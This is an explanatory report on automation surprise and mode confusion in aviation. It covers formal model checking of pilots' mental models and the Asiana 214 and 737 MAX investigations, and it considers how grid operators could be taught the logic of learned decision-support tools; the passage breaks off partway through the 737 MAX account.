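# Automation surprise and teaching operators how automation works: aviation evidence and learned models in grid control rooms

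## Modes, mental models and automation surprise: the background

Automation surprise occurs when an automated system acts, or fails to act, in a way its operator did not expect. The term comes from aviation, where researchers have studied such events since the late 1980s. Most of them are undramatic. A pilot described a typical one in the survey behind de Boer and Dekker's *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017). An airliner is on approach, and the autopilot is following the route stored in the flight management system, the computer that holds the flight plan. When a pilot programs a new approach, the stored route changes to begin at that approach's first waypoint, and the aircraft may turn back to fly there. Nothing has broken, and the pilot who described this knew why it happens, but still reported being surprised for "a fraction of a second."

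Aviation usually addresses automation surprise by teaching pilots how the automation works, so they can predict what it will do. Grid operators may need similar training, but some of the software that developers now build for them learns its behaviour from data, and nobody can write out its logic in full.

### Modes and the autoflight system

A mode is a setting that determines what an automated system controls, what target it aims for and what rules it follows. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, explain the idea with a universal remote control. A viewer presses the VCR button, starts a film, then takes a phone call and presses "mute". Nothing happens, because mute works only in television mode and the remote is still in VCR mode. The button's effect depends on the mode, which the remote doesn't display, so the viewer has to remember it.

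An airliner's autoflight system consists of its autopilot, autothrottle and flight management system. Pilots enter targets, such as an altitude, heading, speed or whole route, and select the modes the system uses to achieve them. A mode then holds its target until a pilot intervenes or the system changes mode without a command. The system does this when the aircraft reaches a target, such as when it levels off at a selected altitude, or when the current mode would take the aircraft outside a protected limit.

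*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) gives an example of such an uncommanded change on the Boeing 737-300. A pilot selects too steep a rate of climb or descent, and the airspeed drifts out of its permitted range. The system then switches from "vertical speed" mode to "level change" mode, and the rate of climb or descent may change sharply although neither pilot has touched anything. A typical transport aircraft has about 25 modes for thrust, lateral path and vertical path, according to a 2004 Boeing report quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008). Sarter and Woods counted at least five methods of changing altitude on one aircraft.

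Pilots track modes on the mode annunciation, the cockpit display that names the active modes and the armed ones, which are waiting for a trigger. The US certification rule *14 C.F.R. § 25.1329* requires an indication of the current mode, armed modes, transitions and reversions. The position of a selector switch does not count as that indication, because it shows what the pilot asked for, which may differ from what the system is doing.

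Mode confusion is believing that one mode is active when another is, or misunderstanding what the active mode does. Sarter and Woods describe a cockpit in which pilots enter a vertical speed and a flight path angle through the same display. A descent of 2,500 feet per minute and a descent at 2.5 degrees look almost the same there, so a pilot who has the wrong mode in mind can read the number without noticing the mistake. Boeing's researchers found the second kind of confusion in some pilots, who wrongly assumed that every vertical navigation mode takes its altitude targets from the programmed flight plan.

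### Mental models and how a surprise develops

A mental model is the operator's understanding of how a system behaves, which the operator uses to predict and explain that behavior. Pilots build theirs from training and experience. *Flightpath Management* (2022), a non-binding circular for airlines from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes monitoring as comparing the pilot's mental model of what should be happening with what the instruments show. A pilot with a faulty model will therefore compare the instruments with the wrong expectation. The FAA wants training to equip pilots to work out what will happen next in a given set of circumstances, and to include strategies for managing "automation surprises".

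The concern goes back to Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher who surveyed Boeing 757 pilots in 1986 and 1987. More than half of those with over a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still did things that surprised them. Wiener used to say that the three most common questions on the automated flight deck were what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, added a fourth, which was how the crew had got into that mode. Ratings alone could not answer such questions, so Sarter and Woods asked 737-300 pilots to describe particular surprises in detail, watched crews converting to a highly automated aircraft, and then put twenty airline pilots through a simulated flight with many events designed to test what they understood.

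From this work, and from a 1997 chapter written with Charles Billings, came the account of automation surprise that most later authors start from. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, hold that the potential for surprise is greatest when three conditions meet:

- the automation acts on its own, without an immediately preceding command;
- users have gaps in their mental models of how it works in different situations;
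- it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

An automation surprise usually starts when a pilot makes a wrong entry or the system changes mode indirectly. From then on, the crew is mistaken about what the automation is set up to do. Crews seldom notice this on the displays, and usually find out only when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have begun its descent or climbs through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then there may be little time left to recover. Woods and Sarter therefore regard these events as breakdowns in coordination between crew and automation, rather than blaming either "human error" or "over-automation".

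Surprise is greatest when all three conditions hold, but it can occur without them all. The pilot of the aircraft that turned back could explain its behaviour, so any gap in the pilot's mental model was small, yet the pilot was still surprised. The three conditions also call for different remedies. Designers can reduce the number and complexity of modes or improve the displays, and Sarter and Woods recommended both alongside better training. Logic training, which teaches how the automation arrives at its behaviour rather than which buttons to press, directly addresses only the gaps in the mental model.

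Automation can still surprise an operator after those gaps are closed, as an incident that happened to Degani on a highway shows. Degani set the cruise control at 40 miles per hour in slow traffic. When the traffic sped up, Degani pressed the gas pedal, drove at 60 for about ten miles and forgot about the cruise control. On the exit ramp, Degani lifted off the pedal and expected the car to keep slowing down. Just below 40, the cruise control took over and the car sped into an intersection, which was empty. In Andre and Degani's analysis, the controls look the same whether cruise control is switched on with no speed set or engaged but overridden by the driver's foot. A driver who does not remember the earlier steps cannot tell which state the car is in, and so cannot predict what it will do, even with a complete and accurate model of the system.

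Surprise also differs from startle, although discussions of pilot training often mention them together. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, define startle as an emotional and physiological response to an abrupt, intense stimulus that seems threatening. The startle reflex typically comes within a tenth of a second. Surprise is the response to an event that does not fit what a person expected and is, at least briefly, hard to explain. A lightning strike on a night when thunderstorms are forecast startles a pilot but is not much of a surprise, whereas a main flight display that silently goes black surprises the pilot without being very startling.

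Chen and colleagues used events like these in a simulator with 26 pilots, who also had to respond to spoken numbers while flying. Higher startle was associated with slower responses to the numbers. Higher surprise showed no significant association, but this is weak evidence that surprise is harmless, because the pilots flew a light twin-propeller aircraft alone, the events were mostly equipment failures and weather, and the researchers want better ways of inducing surprise. *Startle and Surprise on the Flight Deck* (Rivera, Talone and colleagues, 2014) found that surprise is more common than startle in voluntary incident reports. Automation also tends to cause surprise rather than startle, since an event such as an aircraft failing to start its descent makes no sudden noise.

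### The grid control room

A system operator works in a control room and is certified to monitor and direct the high-voltage grid in real time. The operator's screens show power flows on the lines, voltages at the substations, which switches are open, and the system's frequency, which drifts when generation and consumption fall out of balance. Much of the work is preventive. Operators try to keep the grid in a state where suddenly losing any one line or generator would not overload what is left, and software repeatedly simulates such losses to check for overloads. If it finds one, the operator can have power plants raise or lower their output, switch lines in or out, change the connections inside a substation so that power takes another path, or, as a last resort, cut off customers.

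Some grid automation acts without operator input. A remedial action scheme, for example, is a rule-based system that automatically trips (disconnects) lines, generators or load when preset grid conditions occur, often faster than a person could react. This closely resembles an uncommanded mode change in a cockpit.

A decision-support tool is software that recommends actions to an operator, who decides whether to take them. If a line is likely to overload within the hour, the tool might recommend splitting a substation's connections in two, or shifting production from one power plant to another. Unlike an autopilot, it changes nothing until the operator agrees. It can still surprise the operator by recommending something that makes no apparent sense, or by recommending nothing when trouble seems obvious. The operator may have minutes to think, which a pilot near the ground does not, but a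 pilot can notice an error from how the aircraft behaves, and the operator has no such sign. A strange recommendation may be a mistake or a good solution that no one in the room had thought of, and the operator has to judge which before acting on it.

### Three kinds of automation

How well an operator can be prepared for that judgement depends on what anyone knows about the tool's logic. Automation falls into three kinds in this respect.

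When a system follows written rules, an engineer has specified what it does in each condition. A remedial action scheme, for example, might disconnect a named generator if two named lines trip while the flow across them exceeds a set number of megawatts. The mode logic of an autoflight system also consists of written rules. *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (Aviation Today, 2005) reports that researchers from NASA, Honeywell and the University of Colorado found 289 rules governing the changes between vertical modes on the McDonnell Douglas MD-11. Pilot training material documented fewer than half of them. Written rules are thus not always taught, but the missing rules existed, and an airline could in principle have added them to its course.

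Optimisers use a known method to find answers that nobody can work out by hand. Grid companies use them to decide how much each power plant should produce. In a simple version that ignores losses, the program chooses outputs P₁ to Pₙ to minimise the total cost, Σ cᵢ(Pᵢ), while making the outputs add up to demand and keeping every plant and line within its limits. An instructor can teach the objective and the limits, and an engineer can check any answer against them. But with hundreds of plants and thousands of lines, no operator can predict the answer in detail, and a small change in one line's limit may change production at a plant far away. Airline pilots face a smaller version of this problem when the flight management computer calculates a descent. The result depends on the aircraft's position, altitude, speed and energy, and the calculation is hidden from the crew, as Mauro, Loukopoulou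 and Trippe point out in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*.

A learned model gets its behaviour from data or from trial and error, and nobody writes its rules. For example, developers might train a neural network on simulated grid emergencies to propose switching actions. A training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, perhaps millions of them, until its proposals score well. The developers know the data, the scoring rule and all the numbers, but they still may not be able to tell an operator why the network recommends opening one line rather than another, or what it would recommend if the evening were a little colder. Some techniques extract partial explanations, but how far operators can rely on them is a separate technical question.

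Logic training requires somebody who can state the logic, and for a learned grid tool the vendor can do so only in part. According to Mauro and colleagues, pilots can do without the engineering details, but for every mode they must understand what the system controls, which data it uses, what its targets are, and what it will do when it reaches those targets or fails to. The vendor of a learned grid tool can say which actions the tool may recommend and which measurements it takes in. The vendor can also describe the targets, at least as the score that the developers used in training, though a high training score does not guarantee sensible recommendations in conditions the training left out. It is much harder to teach operators what the tool will do in a particular situation. The vendor can run the model on that situation and show the operator the result, but a collection of such results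 is not yet a rule that the operator can apply to the next situation.

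## Theory: when a simplified mental model of automation fails

An autopilot follows rules that apply from one situation to the next, and an engineer can write them out as a state machine. A state machine consists of the states a system can be in, the events that can happen to it, and a table of transitions that gives the next state for each combination of state and event. A lamp with a push button has two states, one event and two transitions. An autopilot's state machine is far larger. Javaux (2005), in *Conception des pilotes automatiques et Facteurs Humains*, counted about 20 modes on the Boeing 737, 42 on the Airbus A340 and 44 on the A380. The next mode often depends on other settings, but the transition table is finite, so a computer can search it.

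A pilot's mental model of the automation can also be described as a state machine, but with fewer states. Pilots leave out most of the transition table because they couldn't keep all of it in mind while flying. This does no harm as long as they can still predict the behavior that matters, such as whether the aircraft will stop climbing at its assigned altitude. Researchers who study automation surprise with formal methods look for situations where the simplified model gives a wrong prediction.

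### An altitude capture, step by step

The standard example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. NASA researcher Everett Palmer described how one crew climbed through its assigned altitude. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) later modeled the case as a pair of state machines.

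On this autopilot, the pitch mode determines whether and how the aircraft climbs. In vertical speed mode it climbs at a set rate, in airspeed mode it climbs at whatever rate keeps a set speed, and in hold mode it stays at its current altitude. If a separate setting, called the arm here, is on, the aircraft levels off at the selected altitude; otherwise it keeps climbing. Near the selected altitude, the autopilot enters a fourth pitch mode, capture, by itself to level off smoothly. When it enters capture, it switches the arm off.

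The crew was level at 2,100 feet when air traffic control cleared it to 5,000. The captain selected 5,000 feet, which armed the autopilot to capture that altitude, and began climbing in vertical speed mode at about 2,000 feet per minute. Passing 4,000 feet, the captain changed to airspeed mode. Three seconds later the autopilot entered capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute, which put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet, and the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The captain then pressed the hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

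The arming had in fact worked. Comparing Rushby's simplified rules for the autopilot with a plausible version of the pilot's mental model shows what went wrong. In the pilot's model, the only thing to track is whether the climb has a limit.

| Event | What the autopilot does | What changes in the pilot's model |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot presses the arm button | Arm switches on, or off if it was on | Limit switches on, or off if it was on |
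| Pilot selects vertical speed, airspeed or hold | Pitch mode changes, arm stays as it was | Nothing |
| Aircraft comes near the selected altitude | If the arm is on, pitch mode becomes capture and the arm switches off | Nothing |
| Aircraft reaches the selected altitude | If in capture, or if the arm is on, pitch mode becomes hold and the arm is off | Aircraft levels off and the limit switches off, if there was one |

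Running the captain's flight through both columns gives this sequence:

| Step | Event | Pitch mode | Arm | Will the autopilot level off at 5,000 feet? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Captain selects 5,000 feet and vertical speed | Vertical speed | On | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Captain selects airspeed | Airspeed | On | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Aircraft comes near 5,000 feet | Capture | Off | Yes | Yes |
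| **4** | **Captain turns the vertical speed wheel** | **Vertical speed** | **Off** | **No** | **Yes** |
| 5 | Aircraft reaches 5,000 feet | Vertical speed | Off | It keeps climbing | Yes |

The two machines first behave differently at step 4. The pilot's model has no capture mode, so it was already incomplete at step 3, but its prediction there was still correct. The error came from an action that is harmless at any other point in the climb. The captain had changed the pitch mode at step 2, and the limit stayed in force. By the same rules, turning the wheel just before the autopilot entered capture would also have been safe.

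### Searching every sequence by computer

Rushby wanted to know whether a computer could find such a case before a crew did. The first step is to state what it means for the two machines to agree. Let L mean that the climb has a limit in the pilot's model, A that the arm is on, and C that the autopilot is in capture mode. The machines agree when

L = A ∨ C,

that is, when the pilot believes in a limit exactly when the arm is on or the autopilot is already capturing. At step 4, L is true while A and C are both false.

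Rushby then used Murφ, a program from Stanford University that starts from the initial states and applies every possible event to each state it reaches until no new states appear. Computer scientists loosely call this kind of search model checking. If the condition fails in any state, the program prints the events that led to the failure. The search took 0.24 seconds to find the sequence that surprised the captain: arm, come near the altitude, select vertical speed.

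Test pilots in a simulator behave more like real crews than a one-variable model does, but they can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences. A search covers all of them if the model is small enough. Rushby kept the model small by leaving out exact altitudes and speeds and recording only whether the aircraft is "near" its altitude or has "arrived". The model also allows impossible sequences, such as arriving before coming near. These can cause false alarms but cannot hide a mismatch of this kind, because the model still allows everything the real aircraft can do.

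The search also found problems in a proposed fix. Palmer and Nancy Leveson, a software-safety researcher, had suggested keeping the arm on until the aircraft reaches its altitude. When Rushby made that change, selecting hold during a climb switched the arm off, although the pilot's model still had a limit. Rushby corrected this and found another mismatch. A pilot who pressed the arm button a second time during capture would expect this to cancel the level-off, but the aircraft would level off anyway. After Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button during capture, the search found no more mismatches.

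These results are about Rushby's rules, and Rushby did not know whether those rules matched the real autopilot exactly. The example also has only 7 to 14 states, depending on the version. Engineers who check computer hardware routinely search tens of millions of states, so size alone need not rule out checking a full autopilot, but this evidence comes from another field.

### Testing a user model together with its display

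Rushby's comparison leaves out what the pilot can see. Michael Heymann, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, and Asaf Degani, the driver in the cruise-control incident, developed a test that includes it. The analyst first describes the machine, the display, the user's model and the task, which is defined by the states the user must be able to tell apart. The analyst then applies each event to the machine and the user's model together and searches the resulting pairs of states for wrong predictions.

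These mismatches take three forms. The user may believe that the machine is in one state when it is actually in another, and the difference matters for the task, as happened with the captain at step 4. The machine may make a change that is missing from the user's model, such as an automatic switch to a mode that a pilot has never heard of. Or the user may expect a change that the machine will not make, as when a pilot presses a button that has no effect in the current mode. If the search finds none of these, the model and display are adequate for that task, even if they leave out many details of the machine.

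The same reasoning can also guide design. In *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, Heymann and Degani propose a formal procedure for generating displays and user manuals from a description of the machine, mainly by merging states that the user never needs to tell apart.

Rushby's original autopilot is small enough to do this by hand. Four pitch modes and an arm that is on or off make eight states. For a pilot who only needs to know whether the climb has a limit, vertical speed, airspeed and hold are interchangeable, because every event has the same effect on the limit in all three. That leaves four states:

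| In capture mode? | Arm | Is there a limit? | Is there still a limit after the pilot selects another pitch mode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Off | No | No |
| No | On | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Off | Yes | **No** |
| Yes | On (pilot pressed the button again) | Yes | Yes |

The model can't be any smaller, because any two of these rows lead to different answers after some sequence of events. The captain's two-state model effectively merged the second and third rows. An instructor could teach the missing piece in one sentence: once the autopilot is in capture, selecting another pitch mode cancels the level-off unless you arm it again.

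The MD-88 also displayed enough information to tell the four rows apart. One window of the mode annunciation showed the pitch mode, and another showed whether the arm was on. When the autopilot entered capture, the first window changed to the abbreviation for capture and the second went blank. A pilot who knew the four-state model and read both windows would have known that the limit was gone.

### Why experience leaves gaps

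A pilot's mental model of the automation may start out complete and lose parts with use. Denis Javaux, then a researcher in work psychology at the University of Liège, tried to explain which parts are lost. In *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results* (1998), he wrote out 44 transition rules for just four modes of the Boeing 737 and compared them with the gaps in pilots' knowledge that Sarter and Woods, and instructors at the airline Sabena, had observed.

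Javaux first tried to explain pilots' mistakes by complexity, scoring each rule by the average number of conditions a pilot has to check before knowing whether the mode will change. A rule that requires three conditions scores 1 + ½ + ¼ = 1.75 if each is as likely to be true as false, because the pilot can stop at the first one that fails. The score did little to predict what kinds of mistakes pilots would make, so Javaux turned to how often pilots encounter each rule and each condition.

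On the 737, pressing the hold switch makes the aircraft hold its current altitude unless it is already following the glideslope, the radio beam that guides it down to the runway. Pilots rarely press the switch while following the glideslope, so they come to remember a shorter rule, that pressing the switch engages altitude hold. Javaux calls this frequential simplification. The shorter rule fails when an air traffic controller asks for a level-off late in an approach, with the aircraft already on the glideslope, and the pilot presses the switch again and again without result.

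In a second distortion, inferential simplification, pilots can fill gaps in their knowledge of seldom-used rules with patterns learned elsewhere. In most climbs on the 737, the autopilot levels the aircraft off at the selected altitude. In a go-around, the crew abandons a landing and climbs away. If two autopilots are engaged, the aircraft then levels off only if the selected altitude was more than 1,000 feet above it at the start and the tail trim suits a single autopilot. Because go-arounds are rare and both conditions usually hold, some pilots apply the ordinary rule. If either condition fails, the aircraft climbs through the selected altitude while they wait for it to level off.

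So flying hours alone should not repair these gaps. If a condition fails once in a thousand uses, the shortened rule gives the right prediction the other 999 times, and each correct prediction is further evidence for it. Experience should make pilots faster and more confident in ordinary cases but no better at the rare one, and it may make them worse at it if they once knew the full rule.

Javaux called the results preliminary. The frequencies came from interviews with instructors, some of whom rarely flew regular airline flights. Most of the gaps were known before the theory explained them, though the instructors confirmed several that Javaux had predicted first. Later evidence is consistent with these results. When Mauro and colleagues asked 202 airline pilots to explain five automation surprises, the share of complete and correct answers ranged from 19% to 86% across the events and was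 unrelated to flight experience.

An Airbus A320 case shows how a transition missing from the pilots' mental model can lead to surprise. *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design* (Crow, Javaux and Rushby, 2000) describes a crew descending steeply on approach in vertical speed mode. As Airbus recommended, the crew has already selected the altitude for a possible go-around, which is above the aircraft. The pilots extend the flaps too early, which lowers the maximum permitted speed below the aircraft's current speed. To protect the aircraft, the autopilot leaves vertical speed mode and heads for the selected altitude, so the aircraft begins to climb.

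This happened several times in airline service, and Airbus then offered a design that stays in vertical speed mode and makes the descent shallower. Crow and colleagues reproduced the surprise in a model with six variables and about ten rules, and the same search found no problem in the new design. Because they already knew about the surprise, the exercise shows that the method can represent such a case, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

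### What follows for training

If an autopilot's logic is finite and written down, a training department can in principle compute the smallest model that is correct for a pilot's task, teach it, and use the same method to check a manual against the machine. Rushby suggested comparing a pilot's model of one aircraft with the logic of another, so that conversion courses could focus on the differences. Some of this has been put into practice. Javaux's work for Airbus included automatically generating standard descriptions of the A380's mode transitions to help support its operating manual and computer-based training. Other researchers have built a tutor around an autopilot's logic.

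Deciding what to leave out is harder. Javaux asked seven Airbus instructors and test pilots to rate how important it is for safety that a pilot knows each condition in 268 possible A340 mode transitions, from 1 (not at all important) to 4 (very important). Conditions that averaged below 2.5 would drop out of what Crow and colleagues call the minimal safe mental model. For engaging both autopilots together, this cutoff removes the limits on pitch and bank angle but keeps the permitted airspeed range.

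The experts agreed on some transitions and differed widely on others. They judged by recalling incidents and accidents, which is a poor way to find dangers nobody has encountered yet. Their ratings missed the A320 type of surprise. Crow and colleagues therefore proposed a computer search that would compare each candidate model with the autopilot's rules and show whether a dropped condition could lead to a wrong prediction.

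A course can teach the full rule for altitude hold in a minute, but Javaux's account implies that pilots will then forget the exception during ordinary flying. They would need to encounter the rare condition again in recurrent simulator sessions, and instructors could use a list of conditions that are almost always true to choose which exceptions to stage.

### Attention, time pressure and memory

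A state-machine model doesn't represent where the pilot is looking or how much time the pilot has to react. In the altitude-capture case, the display changed a tenth of a second before the captain turned the wheel, too late for anyone to read it and stop. *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, an outline of the event, describes the pilot looking at the mode annunciation, the mode then changing automatically, and the pilot reaching for the wheel to make the level-off less abrupt. Even a pilot who knew the four-state model perfectly could have made the same movement. The model would have helped afterwards only if the pilot had looked at the annunciation again in the dozen or so seconds before the aircraft reached 5,000 feet.

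Rushby began to model forgetting by adding an event that randomly flips the pilot's belief about the limit. Mismatches then appeared everywhere. The pilot's own actions stopped causing them when Rushby added a light to the repaired autopilot showing whether the arm was on, and had the pilot check it before every action. Real crews do not check that reliably, and Rushby acknowledged that the method does not cover excessive demands on attention or difficulty recalling the right model.

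A user's model can also decay with time and lack of practice, and fatigue and stress can degrade it further, as Barshi, Degani and colleagues note in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*. In *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, Moses and Shamo (2013) argue that a formal model should also limit how many inferences an operator can make at a given moment, since an operator with seconds to act has little use for a long chain of correct rules. They require only that the operator's beliefs be true and that the operator always be able to recognise when the system is behaving wrongly, which is a lower standard than full prediction.

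None of this is easy to add to the calculation. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) found that people are considerably harder to model than machines, because qualities such as workload and vigilance are difficult to define precisely or measure directly. A clean search therefore shows only that a pilot who holds the model and keeps track of the state will predict correctly. Experiments are needed to find out how many pilots do both.

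### What the method requires

The calculation depends on three premises about the automation, besides a statement of what the operator has to predict.

The analysis requires a finite list of states. Altitude and speed vary continuously, but an analyst can often replace them with a few categories, as Rushby did with "near" and "arrived". This works when the automation's rules change only at known boundaries. In the A320 case, the speed mattered only in being above or below the limit.

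Someone must also know the transitions, meaning what the system does next after every event in every state. These can be hard to establish even for a conventional autopilot. Javaux found the 737's operations manual incomplete, inconsistent or wrong in places, and needed a maintenance manual, interviews and simulator sessions to complete the rules. A specification can also be ambiguous. *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking* (Byrnes and Sturton, 2019) traces 23 transitions whose outcome was not uniquely determined to three ambiguities. Any of these could lead two manufacturers working from the same document to build systems that behave differently.

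Finally, the display must show the mode, or enough information for the operator to work it out. On the Boeing 737 MAX, several systems could move the horizontal stabiliser and push the nose down. Pulling back on the control column stopped the movement if the autopilot was causing it, but not if the cause was MCAS, an automatic system that Boeing added to make the aircraft handle like its predecessor. Barshi and colleagues point out that a designer could predict the result in either case, while a pilot who did not know which system was active could not. As with Degani's cruise control, even an operator who knew the rules would also need to know the mode.

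## Accident investigations: what crews and grid operators did not know about their automation

A computer search can find situations in which an operator's mental model would give a wrong prediction, while accident investigators start with a wrong prediction that contributed to an accident and work backwards. They use recordings, interviews and training records to establish what the people involved believed about their automation and whether they had a chance to learn how it worked.

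### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul struck the seawall in front of a runway at San Francisco International Airport. Three passengers died. The sky was clear, the wind was light, and the automation worked as Boeing had designed it. The trainee captain flying the plane had about 9,700 flying hours, but fewer than 50 on the 777. The monitoring captain was on a first flight as an instructor, and a relief first officer watched from behind them.

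*Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) recounts Asiana Flight 214's approach, based on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The runway's glideslope beam was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye and instruments. About five nautical miles out, they were at 2,250 feet, 450 feet above the published altitude for that point. The trainee then set the selected altitude to 3,000 feet in case of a go-around. This was normal practice, but it put the selected altitude above the aircraft, as in the Airbus A320 surprise that Crow and colleagues modelled.

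The rest took less than two minutes:

1. To lose height faster, the trainee switched from vertical speed mode to flight level change. In this mode the autopilot holds the selected speed by raising or lowering the nose, and the autothrottle sets idle thrust if the selected altitude is below the aircraft or climb thrust if it is above. The trainee expected idle thrust. With 3,000 feet selected, the nose came up and the thrust levers moved forward.
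2. The trainee disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and pushed the nose down by hand.
3. Moving the levers by hand put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD. In HOLD, the motors that drive the levers disengage and thrust stays wherever the pilot leaves it, so nothing was now controlling the airspeed. The word HOLD appeared in green on the mode annunciation, but none of the three pilots noticed it.
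4. At 500 feet the aircraft was at 137 knots, exactly the target speed. But it was only passing through that speed as it slowed. The engines were at 24% of their rated fan speed, when a steady approach needed about 56%.
5. The aircraft sank below the proper path, and the trainee pulled back on the control column, which cost more speed. At about 90 feet and 110 knots, the instructor called out "speed" and pushed the levers forward, too late for the engines to lift the aircraft clear.

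The crew also came close to restoring speed control by accident. Each pilot has a flight director, a display that shows what pitch and bank to fly. If the autopilot and both flight directors are off at the same time, the autothrottle leaves HOLD and resumes controlling speed. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of switching both flight directors off on a visual approach and then turning one back on. This crew didn't follow the habit exactly, and the two were never off together. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors* presentation, Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention this way of resetting the autothrottle, so the pilots had no reason to know that having both off together would restore speed control.

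### What the pilot believed, and why

The trainee told investigators that the autothrottle was "always working". The NTSB identified three gaps in the pilot's understanding: how the autopilot and autothrottle share control of airspeed in flight level change mode, what happens when a pilot overrides the thrust levers in that mode, and when the autothrottle turns itself on.

This last feature, which pilots call "wakeup", explains much of the crew's confidence. Roger Cox, who led the operational side of the NTSB investigation, describes it in *Automation exceptions and flight path management*. If the airspeed stays below a threshold for one second, the autothrottle engages and adds power. With landing flaps set, the threshold is 8 knots below the reference landing speed, which was 132 knots on this flight, so the threshold was 124. Wakeup does not work in HOLD, a mode Boeing added so that pilots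 could take control of the thrust levers for a moment without switching the autothrottle off. A 777 pilot who switched the autothrottle off therefore had more protection against low speed than one who left it on in HOLD.

The trainee had learned the rule without its exception, the kind of gap that Javaux's theory predicts for conditions pilots rarely meet. But the training was also at fault. Cox found that Boeing's operations manual was unclear about the exception and that Asiana's training slides left it out. The simulator session showed wakeup only in situations where it worked. Robert Sumwalt, then an NTSB board member, recalled in an article for Informa Markets that this demonstration had "astonished" the trainee. Many other Boeing 777 pilots whom investigators interviewed didn't know about the exception either.

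One Asiana ground instructor knew about the exception, having run into it on several approaches, and reported warning a class that included the trainee. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) quotes Cox as saying that the instructor called the behaviour an "anomaly", but that Asiana neither changed its manuals nor asked Boeing about it. Sumwalt, however, says the instructor who taught the class did not understand the exception. If the instructor's account is right, the trainee had heard the correct rule but did not have it in mind when it mattered. That would not be surprising, since the trainee would have heard about the exception once in a classroom but had watched the protection work in a simulator.

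### How much of the accident was a gap in knowledge

The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* lists four parts to the probable cause: the crew mismanaged the descent, the trainee unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, the crew did not monitor airspeed adequately, and they abandoned the landing too late. According to the report, Boeing's documents and Asiana's training contributed by describing the autothrottle and autopilot inadequately, as did fatigue, poor communication between the pilots, weak supervision and the trainee's lack of practice at visual approaches.

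Logic training directly addresses only the second part of the probable cause. It might also have helped with the third, because the crew's false belief affected where they looked. Rosenkrans reports that William Bramble, the investigation's human-performance specialist, told a conference that the trainee did not notice the low airspeed for at least 24 seconds. Pilots who think the autothrottle guarantees a minimum speed have less reason to check it. But Bramble thought over-reliance on automation was hard to remove through practice and training, because people under pressure check automated values less as their manual work increases.

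Cox put more weight on flying skill. The crew could see the runway, and at 500 feet they only had to increase thrust to the normal approach setting, whatever the autothrottle was doing. In Aviation Week's *Trapped by Automation Policy*, Cox describes an airline where pilots almost never flew an approach by hand above 1,000 feet and one simulator instructor called manual flying a "big scare for everybody". A pilot with more manual practice might have recovered without understanding HOLD.

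### Recommendations A-14-37 and A-14-38

The NTSB made 27 recommendations. In the first of those in its letter to the FAA, *Safety Recommendation* (2014), it asked the FAA to require Boeing to develop better 777 training on the autothrottle's modes and the logic of its automatic activation, through improved documents, course material and instructor training (A-14-37). In the second, it asked the FAA to require airlines and training providers to give 777 pilots that training (A-14-38). In two related recommendations, it asked for the simulator demonstration to include the circumstances in which the autothrottle does not protect against low speed.

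In another recommendation, A-14-41, the NTSB asked for an expert panel to compare methods of teaching pilots how automation works and identify the most effective ones. It had recommended training on this logic, but it evidently did not think the industry knew the best way to teach it.

The NTSB cannot compel the FAA or a manufacturer to act. Sumwalt wanted the board to also recommend that Boeing redesign the wakeup logic, but he lost that vote three to one. Boeing made the change anyway a few years later, and the 777 autothrottle now wakes up in HOLD too. Sumwalt's account does not cover whether the FAA ever made the enhanced training compulsory. Four years after the crash, while riding in the cockpit of a United Airlines 777, he asked the captain whether the autothrottle would wake up in HOLD at idle thrust. The captain got it wrong, even though the accident had by then made this exception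 famous among 777 pilots. One captain's answer is only weak evidence of how well pilots across the airline understood the exception.

Boeing could have acted earlier. KQED reported that US and European regulators had warned the company about the autothrottle, and Asiana argued that the autothrottle should have kept controlling speed in HOLD. The redesign protects even pilots who never learned the exception or have forgotten it, which training cannot do. When automation follows known rules, designers have reason to question an exception that needs this much teaching.

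### The Boeing 737 MAX: a function missing from the manuals

Asiana's trainee misunderstood one part of how the autothrottle worked, but nobody had told the pilots of Lion Air flight 610, a 737 MAX, that MCAS existed. Boeing did not describe it in the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA did not require training on it. Pilots who already flew the older 737 could qualify on the MAX with a computer-based course.

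The crashes of Lion Air 610 off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019 killed 346 people, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020). In both, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was much too high relative to the airflow, and MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

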